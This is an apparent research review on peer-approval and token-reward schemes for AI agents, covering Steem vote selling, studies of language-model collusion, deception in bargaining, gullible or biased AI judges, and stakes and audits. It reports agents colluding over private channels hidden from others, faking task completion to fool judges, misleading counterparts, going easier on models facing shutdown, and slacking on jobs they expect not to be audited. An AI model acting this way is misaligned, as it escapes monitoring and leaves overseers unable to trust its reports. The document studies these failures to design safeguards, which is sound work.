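In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin argued that these replies share a limit. If the truth is B and 20% of voters take a bribe to say A, the record looks exactly as it would if the truth were A and 80% had taken a bribe to say B. He therefore proposed letting people outside the vote settle serious disputes:

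1. Voters in the majority earn $P$, and the system freezes all deposits for an hour.
2. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can deposit $50P$ to raise an alarm. The system then splits into two copies, each with its own token. One keeps the result and the other reverses it.
3. The person who raised the alarm loses the deposit in the first copy and makes a profit of $50P$ in the second. Each copy also pays $5P$ to the voters it treats as right and takes $10P$ from those it treats as wrong.
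4. Users choose which copy to keep using, and the tokens of the abandoned copy lose their value.

With $P$ at 1 token, an approver that joins a corrupt majority earns 1, while one that disapproves and raises the alarm gains 55. If users reliably abandon the wrong copy, honest voting is the only equilibrium, so honest approvers don't need to rely on their peers being honest too.

Buterin accepted that users can't choose between copies for every decision, so splitting has to be a last resort. Some participants, including autonomous agents that follow a fixed protocol, couldn't tell which copy was right. He suggested that they follow the one whose token has the higher market price. An attacker would have to outbid everybody else to fool them for long.

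A peer-approval scheme has a further problem if its tokens buy computing. A network can copy its ledger but not its machines, so whoever runs the machines would have to settle the dispute by deciding which copy's tokens to accept. Both copies could also survive if users disagree about whether an agent behaved well.

Some schemes use a weaker version of the same idea. The forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* cites UMA, which pays voters in a separate token that should lose value if people find out the voting is corrupt. The post also argues that even the basic scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery. Buterin thought such schemes might work in practice if enough voters were altruistic.

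### Vote selling on Steem

Steem, a blockchain that started in 2016, tested how people behave when their peers' approval earns them money. Users of its main website, Steemit, voted on one another's posts, and the votes determined how Steem divided a daily pool of new cryptocurrency. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) describes the rules, based on the source code. A post's writer received at least 75% of its reward, and its voters shared the rest. A vote counted in proportion to the voter's stake. Each user could cast about ten full-strength votes a day without running down their voting power.

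Steem allowed users to vote for themselves. Monteoliva Mosteiro (2018), in *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation*, estimated that a user who did so ten times a day, on posts written only for that purpose, would increase their stake by 19% a year, though the inputs printed in the thesis imply about 26%. *A Puff of Steem* (2018) simulated 100 honest users alongside 1 to 100 selfish ones and concluded that profitable self-voting may harm the ranking of posts.

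Users with large stakes could also sell their votes. Suppose a vote adds $10 to a post's reward. The author gets $7.50 of that, so paying $6 for the vote leaves a profit of $1.50. The seller gets the $6 and a share of the remaining $2.50. Other authors earn less because the pool is fixed.

Automated services called *bid bots* sold votes on a large scale. A bid bot collected payments from many authors and divided one full-strength vote among them in proportion to what they had paid. Li and Palanisamy found that large stakeholders rented their voting power to these bots. According to Monteoliva Mosteiro, eight of the ten accounts that earned the most from voting in July 2018 were voting bots.

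To measure the trade, Li and Palanisamy examined 18.2 million transfers made up to August 2018. They looked for payments whose only message was a link to the sender's own post, and checked whether the recipient then voted for that post within a week of its publication. Both conditions held for 16.17% of all transfers. The busiest recipient made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million.

That percentage doesn't show how much of the reward pool the bought votes controlled. Counts by Steem users, which weren't peer-reviewed, give some idea. *What is the reward pool share of vote sellers* attributed 28.17% of the value of one day's votes in 2018 to bid bots and paid services, or 33.43% including individual vote sellers. *Steemits Bidbot Business Income Analysis 2018 Half 1* (2018) found that authors sent almost 15% of their rewards in Steem Dollars, a second currency, back to bid bots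 in January and 35.74% in June.

Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* announced that Steem's August 2019 rule change would split rewards equally between authors and voters and add a separate allowance for downvotes, which reduce a post's reward. Before the change, a downvote used up voting power that could have earned money, so voters gave up income when they punished abuse. The vote-selling service Smartsteem explained in *The Future* that, under the new rules, someone whose vote could add $10 to a post could also remove $2.50 without giving up any earnings.

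The equal split made it more profitable to vote for good posts, but did less to discourage vote selling. In the example above, the author now gets $5 and can't afford to pay $6. But the voters' share rises to $5, so the seller can accept a lower price and both sides can still profit.

*Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares behaviour before and after the change. Votes by bots and payments to them fell significantly, but the voting power that users lent to bots did not fall significantly. Users also voted less and wrote fewer posts and comments, and more of them downvoted each other, which the researchers interpret as partly retaliation. The reward split changed at the same time, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of downvotes.

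Bots may have benefited the site in some ways. Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform*, found that people were more active when bots were more active, although the association was weaker for posts with many votes. But a peer-approval scheme needs approval to identify good work, and it may not do so even on a busy network.

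### Whether language-model agents collude

Software agents may collude more easily than Steem's users did. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that agents can exchange large amounts of information quickly and may be copies of one model, and so more likely to share aims. Experiments have since tested whether agents collude when given the opportunity.

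In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. The agents discussed their plans, then each made its own choices. In the main test, two of the agents also had a private channel but were not told to collude. The researchers measured how far the pair's choices pulled the group from its shared goal, and had a language model judge the pair's messages. They report that most of the 19 models they tested showed a tendency to collude.

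"Collusion" may be too strong a word for some of what the researchers observed. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. That could be ordinary teamwork, except that the rest of the group can't see the message. The researchers also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often didn't go through with it.

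In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) asked whether agents would collude when they could refuse. In a four-player game, they offered one agent a secret tool, either a private channel or a set of strategic hints, and described the tool as unfair to the others. An agent that accepted had to pick a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

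Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points made no difference to the eight open-weight models. Two of those eight are described below as exceptions, but only in how they reacted to wording. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel.

The models' responses depended heavily on how the offer was worded. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, accepted every standard offer but always refused the channel when the offer no longer came from the game's designer. The larger Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both tools when the offer called them unfair. When a neutral description left that out, as someone recruiting for an approval ring probably would, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted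 the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording.

The ten models that accepted almost every unfair tool also accepted fair ones at least 95% of the time, so some may accept whatever they are offered. That doesn't explain the two models that had refused, because they accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time under neutral wording.

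Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models keep playing with the tools. In one game, players bluff about their cards and the next player can challenge them, much as an approver can reject bad work. After two players gained a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7% and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result shows more about what a private channel makes possible than about how current agents would use one.

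A few agents that refuse to collude can hinder a ring. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude as its partner for the hints, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. But a ring could learn which agents refuse and stop inviting them.

### Defences and the honest agents they penalise

**Random assignment** prevents members from choosing whose work they approve. In a network of 1,000 agents, four slackers who can choose will always approve each other. If the network instead picks three approvers at random for each job and pays by the fraction that approve, each slacker earns an average of only 0.03 tokens. In the ten-agent network, each slacker still averages 3.3 tokens, the same as when all nine peers vote, because random selection doesn't change the slackers' average share of the approvers.

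Small panels can help a colluding ring. When all nine peers vote under the majority rule, a ring of four never wins approval for bad work. With random panels of three, it does so 23% of the time. A single judge is riskier still, because a briber would have to pay only one agent. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a payment system for agents that holds a buyer's money until an evaluator agent accepts the work, and warn about what happens if somebody compromises that evaluator.

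Random assignment also doesn't stop a public offer to bribe whichever approvers the network picks. And it penalises specialists, because a random approver may not understand their work and the collaborators who know it best will rarely get to judge it.

**Secret ballots** make bribery harder if approvers can't prove how they voted. An approver could then take the money and vote honestly, so a briber has no reason to pay for individual votes. Bittensor hides verdicts only until everyone has voted, to prevent copying. That isn't enough to prevent bribery, because a briber can check the published scores afterwards.

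Rewards can also reveal how an agent voted. If the majority approved a job, an agent can prove that it approved too by showing that it earned the reward for agreeing with the majority. The network would have to combine payments for many jobs so that nobody could work out an agent's vote on any one of them. Even then, an agent could give the briber its login and let the briber vote directly. Members of a ring who trust each other may not need proof of how the others voted.

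Secrecy deprives honest agents of useful feedback, since a worker can't ask a critic what was wrong. An honest approver also can't defend itself against an accusation by showing how it voted.

**Discounts for reciprocal approval** reduce the value of favours. Monteoliva Mosteiro reports a similar proposal by Steemit users to give repeated votes for the same account less weight. In the ten-agent scheme, though, honest approval is also reciprocal, because agents who all work well all approve each other. Counting mutual approvals at half value would cut each honest agent's pay under the fraction rule from 10 tokens to 5, leaving 1 after effort. Under proportional sharing, pay would stay the same because every agent's count would fall by half.

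A discount makes more sense in a large network where honest agents seldom meet twice. There it would mainly penalise long-standing partners and members of small specialist fields. A large ring could avoid it by having each member approve the next, so that no two members approve each other.

**Detection** leaves ordinary approvals alone and looks for suspicious patterns, but it depends on colluders leaving evidence. The Steem study could find trades because buyers put links in their payments, and it would have missed buyers who paid in advance and drew on a balance. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that neither messages nor actions are sufficient evidence alone. Agents may discuss a plan they never carry out, and collusive actions can look like honest mistakes.

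When collusion is rare, a detector can flag more innocent pairs of agents than guilty ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs collude, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest pairs. It will flag 90 guilty pairs and 495 innocent ones. Many of the innocent pairs flagged will probably be close collaborators, or copies of one model that make the same mistakes without communicating.

Approval records may also fail to show who is cheating. If five agents slack and approve only each other while five others work well and approve honestly, the records show two groups of five, each approving only its own members. Every agent has four approvals and earns 10 tokens. Someone would have to look at the work to tell which group is cheating.

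## When approval does not track aligned behaviour

Looking at the work helps only if approvers can tell good work from a convincing fake and want the same things as the people it affects. Even if every approver in the ten-agent scheme has a different owner, takes no bribes and reports what it believes, an agent can still win approval it doesn't deserve, and the whole network can still approve conduct that harms people.

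### The deception arms race

ozb's 2023 proposal left it to each agent to convince the others, through its behaviour, that it was cooperative. A commenter objected that this rewards agents for seeming cooperative whether or not they are. If one agent in a trusting population found a new way to deceive, nothing would stop it until the others learned to detect the trick, and then agents would look for the next one. The commenter expected this to produce agents that deceive well and trust nobody.

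ozb accepted that agents would play this game, as humans do, but thought they could escape it. In ozb's view, real altruism is so hard to fake that evolution favours having some of it, particularly where cooperation pays well and there is little competition for resources. A designer could build a training environment like that and rely on the agents to keep one another in check.

Whether faking is harder than the real thing depends on how closely approvers look. Suppose the ten-agent scheme pays 10 tokens times the fraction of peers that approve. Good work costs 4 tokens and a fake costs $f$. Approvers reject a share $c$ of fakes and, by mistake, a share $a$ of good work. Good work then nets $10(1-a)-4$ tokens and a fake nets $10(1-c)-f$, so good work pays better only if

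$$c - a > \frac{4-f}{10}$$

If a fake cost 5 tokens, ozb would be right, and agents would work well even if approvers couldn't tell fakes from good work. If it costs 1 token, as in the earlier examples, approvers have to reject fakes at a rate more than 30 percentage points higher than the rate for good work. An agent that claims to have finished a job without doing it spends almost nothing, which raises the required gap to 40 points.

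Approvers therefore have to maintain the gap as fakes improve, though they don't have to catch every fake. But they have little reason to improve their checks while fakes are rare. The commenter also pointed out that a deceiver only needs to be cleverer than those who take the time to look closely.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges detect false claims of success. They collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers, and people checked whether each agent had finished its task. 27 models then judged the recordings. The best models did reasonably well overall, but on 284 especially hard recordings none reached 70% accuracy, and the average was 52%, barely better than chance. Judges accepted false claims of success far more often than they rejected real successes, and they relied more on the agent's account than on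 the screenshots.

Human annotators had disagreed about most of the hard recordings, so judges should do better on ordinary jobs. Sun and colleagues also trained two judges to resist false claims of success. These matched commercial judges and cost a small fraction as much as the best ones, which suggests that approvers can learn to detect a known trick. But the recordings came from ordinary models, not from agents that had trained against these judges, so the study did not test whether such agents would learn new ways to fool them.

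ozb's other condition was that cooperation should pay well and resources should be plentiful. Plenty reduces the motive to steal but not the motive to save effort. Under the rule above, no agent's tokens come at another's expense, yet an undetected fake still nets 9 tokens and good work only 6.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied bargaining between agents. The buyer was always willing to pay more than the seller's minimum, so there was always a price that left both better off. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time. However, when only one side knew the other's limit, a language-model judge rated that side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, on a scale where 0 meant outright lying, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful. Despite misleading the other side, the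 better-informed side got the smaller share of the gains.

Training for profit made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they became aggressive in a way that favoured sellers, and their combined gains fell below those of untrained agents. Each negotiation in the tests was independent, so lying couldn't damage an agent's reputation, whereas ozb expected agents to deter liars. Still, the results show that a shared gain isn't enough to make agents honest.

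Training can also make agents less deceptive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that deceived in 21% of cases before further training. The rate was 23–25% after training that favoured the business and 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. The differences are small, and the paper treats them as directional evidence, not as a confirmed replication. Tokens might therefore make agents more honest if approvers reward honesty, but approvers first have to recognise it.

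ozb's argument also requires good habits from training to last in the outside world. The commenter doubted this, because an agent might later find itself somewhere with fierce competition and little reward for cooperation. ozb's answer was to keep the trained "conscience" fixed while the rest of the system went on learning. That would stop the conscience from picking up new bad habits, but it would also preserve any it already had. An agent that learned to cooperate only when others could catch it would go on doing so.

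The commenter's separate worry about the tit-for-tat behaviour ozb hoped for was that agents sometimes misread each other. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each misread one move in a hundred, mistaking cooperation for betrayal as often as the reverse. Each mistake sets off retaliation that only another mistake can end, and over the long run they cooperate half the time. In a peer-approval scheme, agents that punish suspected liars could similarly penalise honest ones by mistake.

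### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when approval itself becomes the training signal. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote competing versions of each message.
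2. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini but each with a different biography, commented on the versions and chose between them.
3. The model trained on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o then looked for false or harmful content in messages about 1,024 new items per task. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

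| Task and model | Win rate of trained model | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

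The abstract's figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, but omits Llama's 28.9% fall. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, with almost no gain in approval. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms that came from different models or training methods.

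El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Training again won more approval, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can therefore make models less honest, but the size of the effect depends on what the audience likes.

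Whether approval tracks aligned behaviour probably also depends on what the audience can check. The simulated people saw only the messages, so they could not spot invented details, much like the language-model buyers that preferred padded listings. Peers that can inspect an agent's work might penalise such inventions. El and Zou make a similar point about real users, who can draw on outside knowledge. When they asked people to choose between product descriptions, the trained Llama model won 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Its appeal therefore carried over to humans, but the result does not show that they preferred false claims, since few of its descriptions contained any.

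### Biased and gullible judges

An agent can also win undeserved approval without trying to deceive anyone. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured whether language models favour answers from their own model family. Models from four open-weight families judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by holding the family being judged fixed and changing the judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make a family with good answers look biased. Answers from the Qwen family won 62.0% of comparisons when a Qwen model judged them and 54.4% on average when models from the other families did, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families did better under their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7.

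Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although the researchers don't claim that familiarity caused it. The models were well behind the strongest available when the paper appeared, so the size of the bias may have changed.

A bias of this size wouldn't make slacking worthwhile in the ten-agent scheme, but it could gradually change who takes part. Suppose seven agents belong to one family and three to another, and all do good work. Peers approve 80% of the other family's work and 86.7% of their own family's. An agent in the larger family has six relatives among its nine peers and nets 4.45 tokens, while one in the smaller family has two and nets 4.15. If the network divides computing in proportion to agents' remaining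 tokens, the larger family's advantage doubles in about ten rounds. As it adds copies, it also gains votes, so its lead grows faster.

Hiding who wrote an answer may not stop a model from favouring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied models that judged medical answers, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. This bias shrank by about 8% when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, though they had expected it to grow. Removing the written marking criteria didn't weaken the bias.

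Persuasive wording can also sway judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. All 14 language-model judges were notably susceptible, often giving the solutions higher scores as a result. Combining several persuasion techniques was more effective, and changing the judges' instructions only partly reduced the effect. Adding persuasive wording takes an agent far less effort than solving the problem, which again contradicts the premise that faking good work is harder than doing it.

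### Norms that agents copy from each other

Even approvers who understand exactly what an agent did may approve of it for poor reasons. In 2022, Köster and colleagues studied how reinforcement-learning agents learn pointless rules. The agents gathered berries, some of which were poisonous with a delayed effect. Eating a forbidden berry marked an agent, and other agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents. In some runs, the researchers also forbade a harmless berry. Agents in those runs learned to enforce and obey the rule against poisonous berries sooner, apparently because the pointless rule gave them more practice. The experiment shows that agents will enforce a pointless rule when rewarded for it, but not that they invent such rules, since the researchers chose the rules themselves.

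Language-model agents can pick up norms just by watching each other. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran about 4,400 small societies of agents, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Agents received arbitrary group labels and played ten rounds of a game in which they shared out points. Chen then tested how each agent treated others in single decisions.

Agents favoured their own group mainly because they had seen its members favour one another. When Chen scripted a history of equal treatment, favouritism nearly disappeared. When the script showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent favoured the other side too. This happened with all 15 OpenAI models, so a designer might be able to establish a good norm by controlling what agents see in the early rounds. A bad norm could spread to newcomers in the same way.

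A group label alone had a large effect when agents lost nothing by giving points away, but the effect collapsed when they could keep the points for themselves. This creates a trade-off for peer-approval schemes. Under an impartial rule, agents lose nothing by approving others, which removes their reason to withhold honest approval but may also make favouritism more likely. Encouragingly, Chen found that stronger models went by an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's behaviour.

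Group loyalty can affect judgements of fact as well. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents personas and found that they accepted wrong answers far more often from peers with similar identities than from peers with dissimilar ones. The effect was larger for more complex questions. Approvers may therefore be least reliable on difficult work, which is where a network most needs them.

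### Leniency towards other models

Agents might also approve of bad conduct to spare another agent the consequences. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges change their verdicts when told how their scores will affect the model they are judging. Three models judged 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In different runs, they were told that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, that high scores would lead to use by millions of people, or nothing about consequences.

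The largest change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses when it had no information about consequences and 23.3% when high scores would lead to wide use. Overall, 58 of 72 comparisons showed more leniency or no change.

This isn't good evidence that models protect one another. If they did, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, but it lowered the same figure by only 2.3 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict. The effect may be hard to detect. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning for 4,560 verdicts, and a keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

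Approvers in a token scheme always know that their verdicts have consequences, which in the I-Coin proposal include deletion. Suppose they rejected fakes as often as DeepSeek-R1 flagged subtly harmful responses, and good work as often as it wrongly flagged clearly safe ones, which was 9.4% of the time. Fakes would then be rejected 23.7 percentage points more often than good work, less than the 30 needed, so faking would net 0.6 tokens more than good work. With the promise of wide use, the gap would fall to 15.2 points and the advantage of faking would rise to 1.5 tokens.

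### People without a vote

A network can harm outsiders even if its approvers are accurate, impartial and strict by their own standards. Suppose a shortcut reduces the effort of each job from 4 tokens to 1 but does damage worth 20 tokens to somebody outside the network. If all ten agents take it and sincerely approve of it, each nets 9 tokens instead of 6. Together they gain an extra 30 tokens a round, while outsiders lose 200. Better identity checks or payments for honest verdicts wouldn't change this, because nobody is lying.

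In the 2023 discussion, the commenter asked what counts as an agent, and ozb answered that it is anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions, and can help or harm you. This definition leaves out people who can't help or harm the agent, such as young children, future generations, and bystanders who never learn which agent harmed them. An AI trained to cooperate with whoever can vote it out has no reason to consider them.

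Another participant proposed that each human should have one vote and that AIs should have only the authority people entrust to them. The commenter asked how agents could learn to respect those votes in a training environment without humans. The reply was that training could include models of humans, but agents would then learn to satisfy the models, even where the models are wrong.

In the example, outsiders need a lot of voting power to deter the shortcut. If they control a share $w$ of each agent's credit and always oppose the shortcut, an agent that takes it nets $10(1-w)-1$ tokens. That is less than the 6 tokens it would net from good work only if $w$ is more than 0.3. Adding one user's vote to those of nine peers gives $w = 0.1$, so the shortcut still nets 8 tokens.

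A veto is stronger, because one affected person can reduce the agent's pay to zero. But it also lets a user refuse good work or demand a share of the tokens for accepting it. An agent that has already spent 4 tokens on a job that pays 10 would do better to hand over 9 than to lose all 10. The network could require reasons for a veto or let a third party review it, but then someone has to oversee whoever judges the veto.

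Votes and vetoes both depend on finding the affected people and giving them time to understand what happened. A customer can review a purchase, but it is harder to consult thousands of people who may each breathe slightly dirtier air because of an agent's factory schedule. Representatives could vote on their behalf, but AI representatives might share the agents' biases, and human ones can review only a small part of what a fast network does.

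### Mixing the approvers

Using approvers from different model families makes it harder for one family's preferences to decide the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight. Equal weight would remove the larger family's advantage in the example above, because extra copies would no longer add votes.

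Lei and colleagues propose telling agents to ignore identity, and combining the views of agents with different perspectives. The instruction may work better against bias from a visible label, such as a persona, than against a preference for familiar text. In the medical study, judges still favoured their own answers when they were not told who had written each one.

Mixing approvers from different model families doesn't remove a bias they all share. The 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested came from many developers, yet they shared a tendency to believe false claims of success. Approvers from different families would also have the same reason to favour a shortcut that saves them all effort. A mixed panel of agents therefore can't replace the votes of people outside the network.

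### Waiting for the outcome

Approvers can judge some conduct better once they know its results. A bridge design that looked sound may fail its load test, and customers may find that a product lacks a promised feature. If the network waits for such evidence, an agent's faked work has to hold up in testing and use as well as convince its peers.

The delay weakens the incentive for agents that care less about later rewards, just as large savings do. If an agent again values a token 10% less for each round it waits, good work stops being worthwhile once the delay reaches nine rounds, even if the outcome always exposes a fake.

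Paying half the tokens at once helps an agent cover its running costs, but it also lets an agent that fakes good work net 4 tokens, even if it never earns the other 5. Good work is more profitable than faking only if the delayed half is worth at least 3 tokens to the agent, so the wait can be no longer than four rounds. The network would therefore have to choose between paying honest agents promptly and waiting long enough to expose slow failures.

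In the other forum proposal from 2023, humans would repeatedly judge whether to approve a policy, instead of judging it once after a set delay. Approvals might start minutes apart and then become less frequent, continuing for a century or more. But a distant approval has almost no effect on an agent that discounts the future, and an agent that no longer exists can't lose tokens. The proposal's author also thought people's ability to judge what they approve might gradually decay.

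Outcomes can be misleading. Paying agents only for results rewards luck, since a careful investment may lose money and a reckless one may succeed. When several agents contribute to an outcome, it may be hard to tell how much each one did, and some harms never become visible. Waiting to see the outcome also doesn't help if the approvers have the wrong values, since they may see all the consequences of a shortcut and still approve of it.

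### Approving reasons as well as results

If approvers also judge an agent's reasons, they can give credit for a sound decision that turned out badly and withhold it from a reckless one that turned out well. In the 2023 discussion, one participant suggested keeping complete logs of what each AI did, knew and thought, so others could work out who was in the right. The commenter doubted that anybody could read an AI's thoughts that reliably, and added that if this were possible, it would be simpler to train the AI directly to have good thoughts and skip the network of voters.

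Asking agents to explain themselves could make approvals less reliable, since the judges in *OSReward* already relied too much on the agent's account. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 ways of writing explanations to mislead models that judge answers about images. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each contained, but the ratings had almost no relation to how badly the explanations misled the judges. A network therefore couldn't protect its approvers just by filtering out flattery, appeals to authority and other obvious rhetoric.

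Approvers would do better to ask for evidence than for explanations. The people who labelled recordings for Sun and colleagues applied this rule strictly, marking a job as a failure if the agent gave the right answer without obtaining or checking it in the software it was using. An agent can't meet this standard with a lucky guess or a confident account of work it never did. However, approvers then have to read the whole record. Labelling and reviewing the recordings took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each one in the final set. A network that generates thousands of jobs an hour could review only a few of them this carefully.

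## Adding stakes and audits, and testing the scheme

A network that can carefully review only a few jobs can still influence how agents do the rest, as long as agents have something to lose and don't know which jobs it will review. A *stake* is a deposit of tokens that the network can confiscate, or "slash", for proven misconduct. An *audit* checks a job against ground truth. Together they give an agent a reason to work well even when its peers would approve bad work. A stake also deters agents that could avoid a fine by returning under a new name, because they would leave their deposit behind.

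### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose the approvers in the ten-agent scheme approve everything, so an agent earns 10 tokens whether or not it works. The result then depends on five quantities:

- $p$, the chance that an auditor checks a given job
- $d$, the chance that an audit of a bad job finds the fault
- $f$, the chance that an audit of a good job wrongly reports one
- $S$, the deposit, which the agent loses if the audit reports a fault
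- $g$, what the agent gains by shirking

An agent that shirks gains $g$ and loses $pdS$ on average. An agent that works well loses $pfS$ on average, through false alarms. Good work therefore pays at least as well as shirking if

$$p(d-f)S \ge g$$

Suppose the network audits 5% of jobs, and audits catch 80% of bad work and wrongly condemn 2% of good work. If slacking saves an agent effort worth 4 tokens, the deposit must be at least 4/(0.05 × (0.80 − 0.02)), or about 103 tokens, to deter it. This works only if losing the deposit matters to the agent, which it does if the agent must replace it to keep working or expects to get it back eventually.

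The network can choose between more audits and larger deposits. The table again assumes that tokens on deposit could otherwise have earned 1% a round and that an honest agent nets 6 tokens before these costs.

| Jobs audited | Deposit needed | Rounds of net pay needed to save it | Honest agent's net pay after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 26 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 103 | 17 | 4.9 |
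| 1% | 513 | 85 | 0.8 |

Most of the cost to honest agents comes from tying up the deposit. False alarms cost them only 0.1 tokens a round on average, the same in every row, because a network that audits less often has to confiscate more each time. But at the 5% rate, that average comes from an honest agent losing 103 tokens, or 17 rounds of net pay, about once in every 1,000 rounds.

Such accidents become much rarer if the network confiscates a deposit only when a second independent auditor agrees with the first. The network then catches 64% of the bad jobs it audits and condemns 0.04% of the good ones. The deposit rises to 125 tokens, but an honest agent loses it only once in 50,000 rounds. The second audit adds little expense because it is needed only after the first has reported a fault. However, two auditors that run the same model may make the same mistake, and then the second audit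 doesn't help.

If newcomers build up their deposit from withheld pay, as suggested earlier, the network can audit them more often in the meantime. It needs to audit a newcomer with 10 tokens at stake with a probability of 51%, and one with 50 at stake with a probability of about 10%. Admitting a newcomer this way would take one extra audit on average over its first ten rounds, 1.5 instead of 0.5. Even so, an agent with no resources and no backer couldn't afford to work unpaid for that long.

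Honest approval reduces the deposit needed to deter shirking, because it reduces what an agent gains by shirking. In the earlier example with somewhat lenient judges, an agent gained 0.63 tokens a round by faking good work, and a deposit of 16 tokens would remove that gain. Audits therefore require a much smaller deposit when they make up for imperfect approval than when they replace it.

Stakes and audits can also protect people who have no vote. Agents might sincerely approve of a shortcut that saves each of them 3 tokens but harms outsiders. If auditors are accountable to those outsiders and treat the shortcut as a fault, a deposit of 77 tokens deters it, however many agents approve.

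### When no deposit is enough

An agent can't lose more than it has deposited, so some misconduct is too profitable to deter. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes an agent hired to look for flaws in a smart contract that handles $10 million. If the agent could conceal a flaw and use it to take all the money, deterring it would require a deposit of $256 million at the 5% audit rate. Even if auditors checked every job, the deposit would have to be $12.8 million, more than the contract holds.

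The deposit also depends on what the agent gains, which can be much less than the harm it does. If the shortcut does damage worth 20 tokens, an agent that takes it anyway forfeits an average of only 3 tokens each time. To cover the damage, the deposit would have to be 500 tokens. No payment can undo a death or recall a leaked secret, so a network has to prevent such harms in advance, for example by restricting what agents can access or requiring a person to authorise the step. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of agents on blockchains, similarly treat deposits as a weaker safeguard that may be acceptable for low-risk assistants. They want cryptographic proof for high-stakes autonomous action, although a proof that a program ran correctly doesn't show that running it was a good idea.

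Audits are less of a deterrent if agents can tell which jobs auditors will check. An agent that always knows will work well on those jobs and slack on the others, where $p$ is zero and no deposit can deter it. Even if an agent recognises only four out of five audits, the chance of an audit on any job that looks safe is about 1%, and the deposit has to rise from 103 tokens to 492. Avida's programs exploited the same weakness when they behaved differently in a test environment.

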